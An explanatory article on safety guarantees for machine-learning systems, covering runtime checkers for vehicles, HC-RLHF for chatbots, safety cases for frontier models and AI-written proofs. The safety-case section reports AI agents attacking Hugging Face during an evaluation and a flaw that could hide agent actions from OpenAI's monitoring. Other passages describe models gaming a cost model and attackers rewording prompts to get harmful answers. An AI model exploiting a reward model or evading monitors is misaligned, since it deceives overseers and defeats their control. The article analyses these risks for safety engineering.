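A checker that intervenes too often can make a system useless, and sometimes more dangerous. If a truck's checker examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, it will intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving, or on roughly every second trip on Aurora's 15-hour route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. If each intervention is an emergency stop on a motorway, the vehicle behind might not stop in time.

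One remedy is to require agreement between sensors. The framework with the comfort channel switches to its fallback if the vehicle breaks two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. Suppose there are three independent channels, and each raises a false alarm in one check in 1,000 and misses one hazard in 100:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
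| Any one channel triggers the fallback | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Any two channels trigger it | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring two channels to agree cuts false alarms a thousandfold, but the system misses about 300 times as many hazards.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, compare how different designs interfere with the learned controller. Filters that adjust each action can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth near the limit. Simplex confines the learned controller to a proven region of attraction, which may be much smaller than the true one. To give the learned controller more room, they provide several safe controllers and calculate the region for the current conditions. A monitor can also reduce switching by waiting until the machine is well inside the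 safe region before it returns control.

*Neural Simplex*, an earlier variant, reduces needless fallbacks by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception. The extra communication may improve performance, but engineers must show that a fault in the learned part can't spread to the safe part.

Designers can loosen the rule instead, but each time they do, they assume that something else won't happen. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) notes that an extension of RSS for potentially dangerous situations could make cars drive too cautiously. A rule can also keep a vehicle safe at every step but leave it unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining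 budget.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

The braking check needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same neural network that steers the car, and the network fails to detect a parked lorry, the planner proposes to drive on and the check passes. Bagnell notes that invariants have the same weakness, since a rule against leaving the roadway works only if the software can identify the roadway.

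The National Academies report finds that learned perception has significant error rates and will never be perfect. A system can try to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, but if that detector also uses machine learning, it will make mistakes too. The report agrees with Dietterich that a network probably can't recognise unfamiliar objects reliably. It adds that engineers can't check before deployment whether their test objects represent the ones the system will encounter.

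The usual solution is to have the checker perceive its surroundings differently from the system it checks. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a separate perception path with simpler, non-AI algorithms. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a safety channel with its own sensors and a simplified model of its surroundings.

Mobileye says that the probability of missing an object is the product of the probabilities for its two subsystems. If each misses one critical object in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in 100 million. But suppose that 1% of each subsystem's misses come from a shared cause, such as spray from a lorry that blinds both the cameras and the lidar. Both then miss the same object about once in a million, which is 100 times more often. Testing each subsystem separately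 wouldn't reveal this, because each would still miss one object in 10,000.

Physically separating two channels doesn't prove that they are independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* lists shared power, processors, timing and memory among the things a safety case must examine. *GURU* notes that identical copies of software contain identical faults, so nuclear engineers use deliberately different designs. Two channels can also share an assumption. If both expect 6 m/s² of braking on a road that allows only 4, using different sensors won't correct the error.

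### When there is no safe fallback

A Simplex guarantee requires a backup that can keep the machine safe, starting from any state in which the backup might take over. A small rover can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly and land it.

Stopping can be dangerous on the road too. Aurora's trucks have redundant steering, braking, power and computing so they can keep driving after a fault. If possible, they leave the motorway and stop at a chosen place on a side road, because a truck on the hard shoulder is a hazard. The fallback therefore involves more driving, which requires working sensors and a plan.

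An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove what it has already delivered, which may keep lowering blood sugar for hours. If it stops for too long, the patient can develop a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Neither stopping nor continuing is always safe, so the pump also has to warn the patient, who can eat sugar or inject insulin by hand.

Some partly automated cars hand control to a human driver when they leave the conditions they were designed for. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time, more than twice its stopping distance on a dry road. The automated system has to drive safely for those five seconds in the conditions that triggered the handover.

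## Guarantees for language models

A braking check uses distances and speeds, which sensors can measure, but there is no agreed formula for how harmful a piece of text is. If a chatbot on the clinic's website says "Take eight units of insulin", that could be good advice for one patient and could put another in a coma. Reviewers also disagree about harm. If a parent asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a child, one reviewer may want the chatbot to refuse, while another may think refusing is harmful.

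The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Language models read text as tokens (words or fragments of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A verifier can cover a huge set of inputs, but the property must be written as inequalities, and the sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny.

A statistical guarantee needs only a sample of prompts, but users adapt their prompts to the answers they get. Suppose 1 in 1,000 rewordings of a forbidden request gets a harmful answer. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but an attacker who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A low average rate of harmful answers to ordinary patients' prompts doesn't limit that attacker's chance of success.

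### HC-RLHF

Many developers shape a chatbot's behaviour with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a developer has little control over how the chatbot trades one for the other.

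In *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge helpfulness and harm separately. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harm judgements, then trains the chatbot to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero. As with other constrained training, the chatbot may meet this limit on the training prompts but break it on new ones.

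Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a Seldonian safety test. In their method, HC-RLHF, the constraint function g is the chatbot's average cost minus the tolerance τ. The algorithm splits the prompts into candidate data and safety data as usual, but it trains the chatbot on the candidate data under a pessimistic constraint:

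average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

It then uses the cost model to score the trained chatbot's answers to the safety prompts, and applies the *t* version of the safety test to those scores. If the chatbot fails, the developer can go back to the original model.

The margin K makes the chatbot more likely to pass the test. K is four times the usual *t* margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the safety data. The margins are enlarged because checking the constraint repeatedly on the same prompts during training tends to produce overconfident estimates. With 128 answers in a batch, 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5. The training target is then an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a chatbot that meets the training constraint should pass easily.

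The proof is the same as for other Seldonian algorithms and relies on the *t* bound's usual assumption of normality. The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound on average cost with zero without subtracting τ. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but a developer who wants a stricter limit, such as −4, has to compare the bound with −4.

### Thirty trials without a rejection

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. To measure the failure rate, they ran it 30 times on the smallest model with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training examples each time. They checked each resulting chatbot on a large held-out data set, and none broke the constraint. The exact binomial upper bound on the true failure rate is about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows.

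Every candidate also passed the safety test. The experiment is evidence that pessimistic training produces chatbots with low cost scores, but it provides very little evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe one. A more informative experiment would run the test on many chatbots slightly over the limit and count how many passed.

The limit may also have been easy to meet. In a second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers tried five values of τ from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF, which has no safety test, met the limit at 0, −4 and −7 but broke it at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met it at all five values. The researchers ran each setting only once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

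They also compared the answers from the two methods on the same Llama model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Overall, 83 prompts on sensitive topics | 23 | 46 | 14 |

The counts in the last row are calculated from the reported percentages. The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the advantage in harmlessness is borderline. If the two methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about one time in five. A language model is also an imperfect substitute for human judges, especially in judging harm.

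### Average cost and actual harm

HC-RLHF guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chatbot's average score from the cost model is at most τ. A developer who wants to claim that the chatbot is harmless must also show that the score measures harm, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

The cost model learns from comparisons. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that people would call it more harmful is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of two points gives 88%, whether the scores are 1 and −1 or 101 and 99. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero should be. Safe RLHF deals with this by adding terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out, so a negative cost doesn't necessarily mean an answer is harmless. Before choosing τ, a developer would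 need to have people label some answers, then check which scores correspond to harm.

The constraint also limits only the average score. If 90% of answers score −4 and 10% score 20, the average is −3.6 + 2 = −1.6. This average meets a limit of zero even if every answer that scores 20 is dangerous. A developer could instead limit the share of answers that score above some threshold.

A harder problem is that the chatbot is trained against the same cost model that the safety test uses. Chittepu and colleagues note that when a chatbot is trained too heavily on a learned reward model, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. The same could happen with costs, for example if the chatbot learns to phrase dangerous advice so politely that the cost model scores it as harmless. Fresh prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the cost model would make the same mistake on them.

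The clinic could avoid much of this by paying reviewers to label a fresh sample of 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless and applying the exact binomial bound to the labels. That would be slower and more expensive, but it would bound the rate of harm as the reviewers judge it. The bound would still apply only to prompts like those in the sample. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also assumes the prompts don't change after deployment, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

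### Filtering out doubtful claims

The clinic may also want to know whether the chatbot's answers are true. *Conformal factuality*, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, deletes doubtful claims from an answer so that the rest is probably correct. It sets the deletion threshold with the same kind of calibration as conformal prediction.

A language model first splits an answer into separate claims. Each claim then gets a score, which could be the number of fresh answers to the same question, out of ten, that agree with it. Here is an invented answer about amoxicillin:

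| Claim | Fresh answers that agree | True? |
|---|---|---|
| It is an antibiotic | 10 | Yes |
| It is a type of penicillin | 9 | Yes |
| It doesn't cure colds | 8 | Yes |
| It went on sale in 1958 | 4 | No |

The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. In this answer, any threshold from 4 to 7 would delete the error and keep everything else.

To set the threshold, the clinic collects 99 typical questions and has experts check every claim in the chatbot's answers. For each answer, it records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if all the claims are true. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded scores. The next filtered answer then has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims, if the new question and the 99 collected questions are exchangeable.

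An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee holds even if the filter deletes everything. The filter would do so here if at least 10 of the 99 answers contained a false claim that all ten fresh answers repeated. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, and a model that has learned a common myth may repeat it every time. In a research demonstration on factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto reported more encouraging results, guaranteeing 80–90% correctness while keeping most of the original output.

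The guarantee also depends on the experts' labels. If they mark a false claim as true during calibration, the threshold may be too low. Deleting claims can change the meaning of what remains. For example, the filter might keep "you can take ibuprofen for the pain" and delete "but not if you have a stomach ulcer". Since the 90% is an average over questions, the chatbot could be much less reliable on rare diseases than on colds. The method limits false claims, not harm in general, so accurate instructions for making a poison would pass the filter.

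### Checking answers against a written policy

The lender's chatbot mostly answers questions about the lender's own rules, so its answers can be checked more exactly. Amazon offers a tool for this, called Automated Reasoning checks, in Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. Unlike HC-RLHF, the tool is a commercial product, and it has been generally available since August 2025.

First, a language model translates the written policy into variables and logical rules, which the lender's staff can review and test. Suppose the policy lets borrowers defer a payment if they have had the loan for at least 12 months and have missed no payments in the past six. The rule would be:

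can defer = (months held ≥ 12) and (missed payments = 0)

A borrower then writes, "I've had my loan for 14 months and missed one payment last month. Can I defer the next one?" The chatbot drafts the answer "Yes". A language model translates the exchange into two facts (months held = 14, missed payments = 1) and a claim (can defer = true). A solver then works out whether the claim could be true, and whether it could be false, given the rules and the facts:

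| Could the claim be true? | Could it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The claim follows from the policy |
| No | Yes | The claim contradicts the policy |
| Yes | Yes | The answer depends on facts that nobody has given |
| No | No | The facts and rules contradict each other |

In this case the claim contradicts the policy, so the application can block the answer or ask the chatbot to correct it. If the borrower hadn't mentioned missed payments, the third row would apply, and the chatbot should ask about them.

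The solver proves its result, so the result is correct if the formulas are. Most of the risk is in the translation into formulas. The written policy may mean that the 12-month rule is one way to qualify, while the formula makes it the only way. The check would then reject a correct answer about a separate hardship scheme. The later translation can also fail. If the borrower says "I was late once in the spring", the language model has to decide whether a late payment is a missed one and whether spring was within the past six months. If it gets either wrong, the solver's proof will be based on false information about the borrower.

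The check also can't assess claims that the rules don't cover, such as a chatbot's statement that "there's no fee" when the policy has no variable for fees. Amazon's system compares several translations of the same text to catch ambiguity, but this fails if they all contain the same mistake.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but "up to" makes this a best case, and a statistical guarantee would need a bound on the worst case. The figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong answers marked as valid, which are the ones that could mislead a borrower. A lender could measure this by having staff review 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the check marked as valid. If three were wrong, the exact binomial bound would put the error rate among answers marked as valid below about 0.8% at 95% confidence, for similar questions.

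### Safety cases for frontier models

These methods need a fixed set of prompts, claims that experts can check, or a written policy. Frontier models, the most capable in existence, can also write software and act on other computers, and developers discover some of their abilities only after training. Anthropic, which builds such models, wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety was "probably infeasible". It proposed safety cases instead, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and expected a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages.

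*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have been shown to be credible. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

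#### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the clinic's chatbot, the claim might be "the chatbot rarely gives patients harmful advice", and the evidence might be an HC-RLHF safety test on 4,000 prompts. The argument would have to explain why a low average harmfulness score means that harmful advice is rare, and why the 4,000 prompts resemble patients' questions. HC-RLHF's proof covers neither point, so reviewers should spend most of their time on the argument.

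Lee and colleagues explain why this is harder for AI than for an aircraft. Aircraft engineers start with a detailed specification, list how each part can fail and collect evidence about each failure. A language model has no full specification of its behaviour, and a new way of prompting it can reveal abilities that nobody tested. Often there are no agreed correct answers either, so developers argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even if nobody ever certified those. If a firm rents its model, the supplier may also update it without notice. The clinic's 4,000-prompt test would then be evidence about a model that it no longer uses.

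Lee and colleagues offer templates for these situations and want developers to update safety cases as new test results come in. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) come from safety engineering and law. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched so far.

#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations as their scope. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, and not to the model's later use inside or outside the company. According to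 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The technical safeguards have three parts:

- **Alignment training:** Developers check the training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because its behaviour in tests may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.
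- **Containment:** Developers isolate the model from other systems and use earlier versions of it to look for ways out.
- **Monitoring:** Software watches the model's actions for signs of misbehaviour, alerts a person on call and can pause the training run. Developers keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

The technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

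These are sensible engineering controls, but they don't bound the probability of harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that fully implementing the list would be a large improvement, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because such an attempt is evidence that the safety case depends on that safeguard.

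By November 2026, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolating the model and trains frontier models without live internet access. It uses several layers of protection in case one fails. As with Mobileye's two sensor systems, the benefit depends on the layers not failing for the same reason, and a model skilled at hacking might defeat both its containment and its monitor.

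Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these layers. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access to its internal models, data and monitoring systems. Such access lets outsiders check the evidence in a safety case, whereas Guidehouse had little means of checking Meta's totals.

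OpenAI's leaders have also proposed requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce this. The proposal would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

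## What a guarantee costs in data, accuracy and labour

Anthropic wanted safety cases to ideally include a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Testing alone can provide such a bound only for fairly common failures, because confirming a lower failure rate takes more trials.

### Three billion trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a run:

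(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 trials. When p is small, the number needed is very close to 3/p, or about 3 billion trials for a rate of 1 in a billion.

Hoeffding's inequality is far more expensive. Its margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the margin takes four times the data. The clinic's margin was 3.87 percentage points with 1,000 tumours. It would be 1.94 points with 4,000 and 0.97 with 16,000. Even if no case fails, the margin has to be no bigger than the rate the engineer wants to rule out:

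| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, exact bound | Clean trials, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

These are minimums. A single failure raises the required number of trials from 2,995 to about 4,740. A system's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of finishing the trials without a failure. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it will complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000.

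### The gap between two kinds of engineering

The National Academies report compares an error rate of 5%, which counts as excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The two figures differ by a factor of 50 million, though they aren't strictly comparable, because the first is per image and safety standards usually count failures per hour. But the per-hour rate is no easier to test, since a thousand trucks driving day and night would need more than 340 years to complete 3 billion hours.

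According to the report, statistical learning alone has essentially no chance of closing this gap, and the assumptions behind statistical guarantees fail in practice. A larger sample from the wrong population doesn't fix those assumptions.

Safety engineers reach a failure rate of one in a billion by combining parts and multiplying their failure rates, rather than by running 3 billion trials. If a system fails only when two independent channels fail together, each channel can fail as often as once in 31,600 trials. Showing this takes about 117,000 clean trials per channel, with δ split between the two tests. Nearly all of the reduction in trials depends on the channels being independent, and a shared cause of failure can make them dependent, as with Mobileye's two subsystems.

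*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Dietterich, a member of the committee behind the report, as saying that machine learning researchers focus on average accuracy while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. Restricting a truck to dry motorways makes it easier to collect trials that resemble the truck's work, though it doesn't reduce the 3 billion.

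Such data rarely exist already. Dietterich says that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business and have little to do with the setting where the system will run. The National Academies report lists the need for better tools to specify and collect the right data as a research gap.

### The clinic's bill

For limits of a few per cent, the numbers are manageable, but the clinic still pays in several ways.

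A safety guarantee requires keeping some data out of training. The 20/80 split described earlier leaves 250 malignant tumours for training and 1,000 for the safety test. With the exact binomial bound and a 5% limit, a classifier can miss up to 38 of the 1,000, or 3.8%, and still pass. If the clinic reversed the split, the classifier would train on four times as many malignant tumours, but it could miss only 6 of the 250 test cases, or 2.4%. The reversal helps only if the extra training data lower the classifier's miss rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

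Labelling the scans also costs money. Finding 1,000 malignant scans would require confirming the diagnoses on 100,000. At two minutes a scan, that would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two working years.

A guarantee reduces accuracy in two ways. First, the constraint itself limits the classifier. One that may miss only 5% of tumours has to flag more healthy patients than one with no limit, however much data the clinic has. Second, the clinic has to aim below the limit to prove that the classifier meets it. With 1,000 test cases, the highest miss rate it can observe and still pass is 3.8%. With 10,000 cases, that rises to about 4.6%, so this second loss shrinks as the data grow.

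The measured losses in accuracy vary widely. Errors in predicting Brazilian students' grades grew slightly, while the competition's image classifiers lost 27 percentage points of accuracy when developers trained them to withstand larger pixel changes.

Then there are the refusals. The safety test limits the chance of accepting a bad model, but it can also reject a good one:

| True miss rate (limit 5%) | Chance that the test refuses the model, 1,000 cases |
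|---|---|
| 2% | Almost zero |
| 3% | 6% |
| 4% | 59% |

Suppose the clinic's old classifier misses 8% of tumours and the new one misses 4%. The new one meets the limit, yet the clinic will probably have to refuse it. If so, until the clinic has collected more data, it will miss four more tumours in every hundred than it would with the new classifier. δ doesn't measure this harm, because a refusal never counts as a failure. Scarce data also made refusals common in the house-price and foster-care experiments.

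The clinic has to repeat most of this whenever it updates the model. Dietterich wants developers to detect new kinds of input once the system is in use, collect data on them, then retrain and revalidate the system. If the clinic retrains every month, it needs data on about 350 new malignant tumours for each revalidation.

### Computing time and delay

Formal verification needs no such sample, but it can use a lot of computing. A verifier that takes 100 seconds to check the inputs close to one scan would need more than 11 days for 10,000 scans, and each new patient's scan would still need its own proof. Randomised smoothing shifts the computing to daily operation, because the clinic has to run the network 1,000 times or more for each patient.

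Proof time also depends on how much the specification covers. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of language models on real software faults, compares several specifications for the same one-line fix. The proof took 3.5 seconds when the specification covered only the object that the code changed, and 19.9 seconds when it also covered the program's permission to change the object and both ways the operation could end. The fuller specification was harder to write, but fewer wrong programs could satisfy it.

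A clinic that rents its model may want a different sort of proof, one showing that the model answering patients is the one it tested. Without such proof, the clinic has to take the supplier's word that its test results still apply. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its academic and industry partners, provides this proof but does not limit what the model says. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the overhead on a 400-billion-parameter model was about 72 times per graphics processor, and checking a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

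Run-time checks usually need far less computing, but they add delay, so a moving vehicle needs a larger gap to the one ahead. In the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example, a check that added 0.1 seconds to the rear car's response would widen the minimum gap from 22 m to almost 25 m and cut the lane's capacity by 9%, from 2,667 to about 2,415 cars an hour. In a building that warms by a degree or two a minute, the same delay would make no practical difference.

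### seL4: half a day per line

The code around a model also needs assurance. A proof that the braking formula is correct is of little use if the program that applies it has a bug. Engineers have been proving properties of ordinary software for decades, and the usual benchmark for the effort involved is seL4, a *kernel* (the core program that controls what other software on a machine can do).

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That is 19 lines of proof for each line of code. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years. Eleven of those were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The total comes to about half a working day per line of code. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some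 hand-written low-level code were correct.

A firm that updates its software every month may worry more about maintenance. After one change to seL4, the engineers needed about a person-year to update its proof.

seL4 is towards the expensive end. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts the usual ratio of proof to code at between 3:1 and 10:1, with large projects often taking experts years. As a result, engineers have mostly reserved proofs for components such as kernels, compilers and cryptography.

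Writing the specification is a separate bottleneck, according to the same paper. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, mathematicians set out to check a difficult modern theorem by computer. A team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They had a precise mathematical statement to work from, while a lender has to start from a vague requirement such as "treat men and women fairly".

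### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification, long "a bit of a fringe pursuit", into mainstream software engineering. Work published since supports his view that AI reduces the labour of writing proofs.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers. This is far less than the 20 person-years that seL4 took, but the comparison exaggerates how much effort the agents saved, because they could build on methods from earlier projects and xv6 is a different kernel with a different proof. The $3,000 also excludes the labour of the people involved, who wrote 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day, totalling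 160,000 words.

In October 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published a much larger project. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, which check whether a program crashes when given huge numbers of generated inputs.

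A fuzz test can try only some inputs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points (places where outside data enters a library) would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, an independent proof checker, confirmed that each proof matched its specification. The work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so a fuzz test would be unlikely to reach it. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

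The 180 million lines are about 1,100 times the length of seL4's proof, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks them. But Rocq can't check whether Claude correctly translated a fuzz test into a specification. If a specification leaves out a dangerous kind of input, the proof is still valid and the library can still crash. People therefore need to review the 239 specifications, and it matters who does this and how carefully. РБК-Украина doesn't mention such a review or give a price, though it reports that Anthropic expects the cost to fall.

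Anthropic cautions that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The programs also had to be single-threaded and written for RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux. Most servers use other processors, and many programs run several threads at once.

lean-zip is a compression program with proofs for the steps that compress and decompress data. *log who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte file that crashes it. The file is labelled as holding several exabytes, and the program accepts that figure and tries to reserve that much memory. The bug is in the code that reads the file's header, and the proofs never covered that code.

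### What cheaper proofs leave unpaid

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them. Its author, a formal-methods specialist who worked with a fleet of AI agents, still finds that verification is now worth the effort, because a proof checker can reject bad work as fast as the agents produce it. He acknowledges that his experience may not carry over to others.

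A firm with a learned model saves labour mostly on verifying its ordinary code. Trying to prove that the safety-test code meets a correct specification would expose a mistake like the missing tolerance in the printed HC-RLHF algorithm. Engineers could also prove that a truck's braking check computes the stopping distance correctly, and repeat the proof after every software update without spending a person-year on it. This makes run-time limits more attractive because their guarantee depends on a small amount of ordinary code, though someone still has to measure the braking rate that the proof assumes.

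Cheaper proofs help the clinic even less, because statisticians proved the binomial bound long ago and anyone can use it for free. The clinic spends its money on collecting examples of tumours with confirmed diagnoses, which better proof writing doesn't supply. It also still has to hold back data for testing, flag more healthy patients and sometimes reject a good model.

It is also unclear whether AI can take over writing specifications as easily as it did for the 123 libraries. "The program doesn't crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any library, and programmers had already written the fuzz tests that Claude started from. There is no comparable starting point for "the network recognises pedestrians" or "the chatbot gives harmless advice". Claude could draft a specification for either, but people would still have to decide whether it described what they wanted.

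## The software tools and what they lack

Once a lender has chosen its constraint and collected its records, it needs software to train the model and run the safety test. The Seldonian Toolkit is free software that includes an interface for writing constraints, a Python library called the Engine that trains and tests a model, and an Experiments library that shows how the method performs with different amounts of data.

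### Running the toolkit

In the graphical interface, an engineer uploads the data, names the columns that hold sensitive attributes and drags blocks into place to build a constraint. The ready-made block for ratios has a limit of 0.8, which Seldonian ML replaces with 0.9 in the example with German borrowers. The interface then saves the data, model and constraints in a single specification file.

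The Engine accepts only numbers, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*. The engineer has to convert every category to numbers first and list the column names in a separate file. If the names are in a different order from the columns in the data file, the constraint could compare the wrong groups.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* gives a short working script that generates 1,000 points in which y is x plus random noise, then fits a line under two constraints, each with δ = 0.1. The mean squared error must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25. The lower limit is there to create a conflict with the goal of accuracy. The Engine trains on 400 points and tests on the other 600. It reports that the test passed and returns the line y = 0.169 + 0.174x.

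The best line has a slope of 1, but the second constraint rules out such a good fit. On the safety data, the returned line's error was about 1.61, and the Engine bounded the true error between 1.49 and 1.73. Because the data are invented, we can calculate the true error as 1 + 0.169² + (1 − 0.174)² = 1.71, which is within the bounds and meets both constraints.

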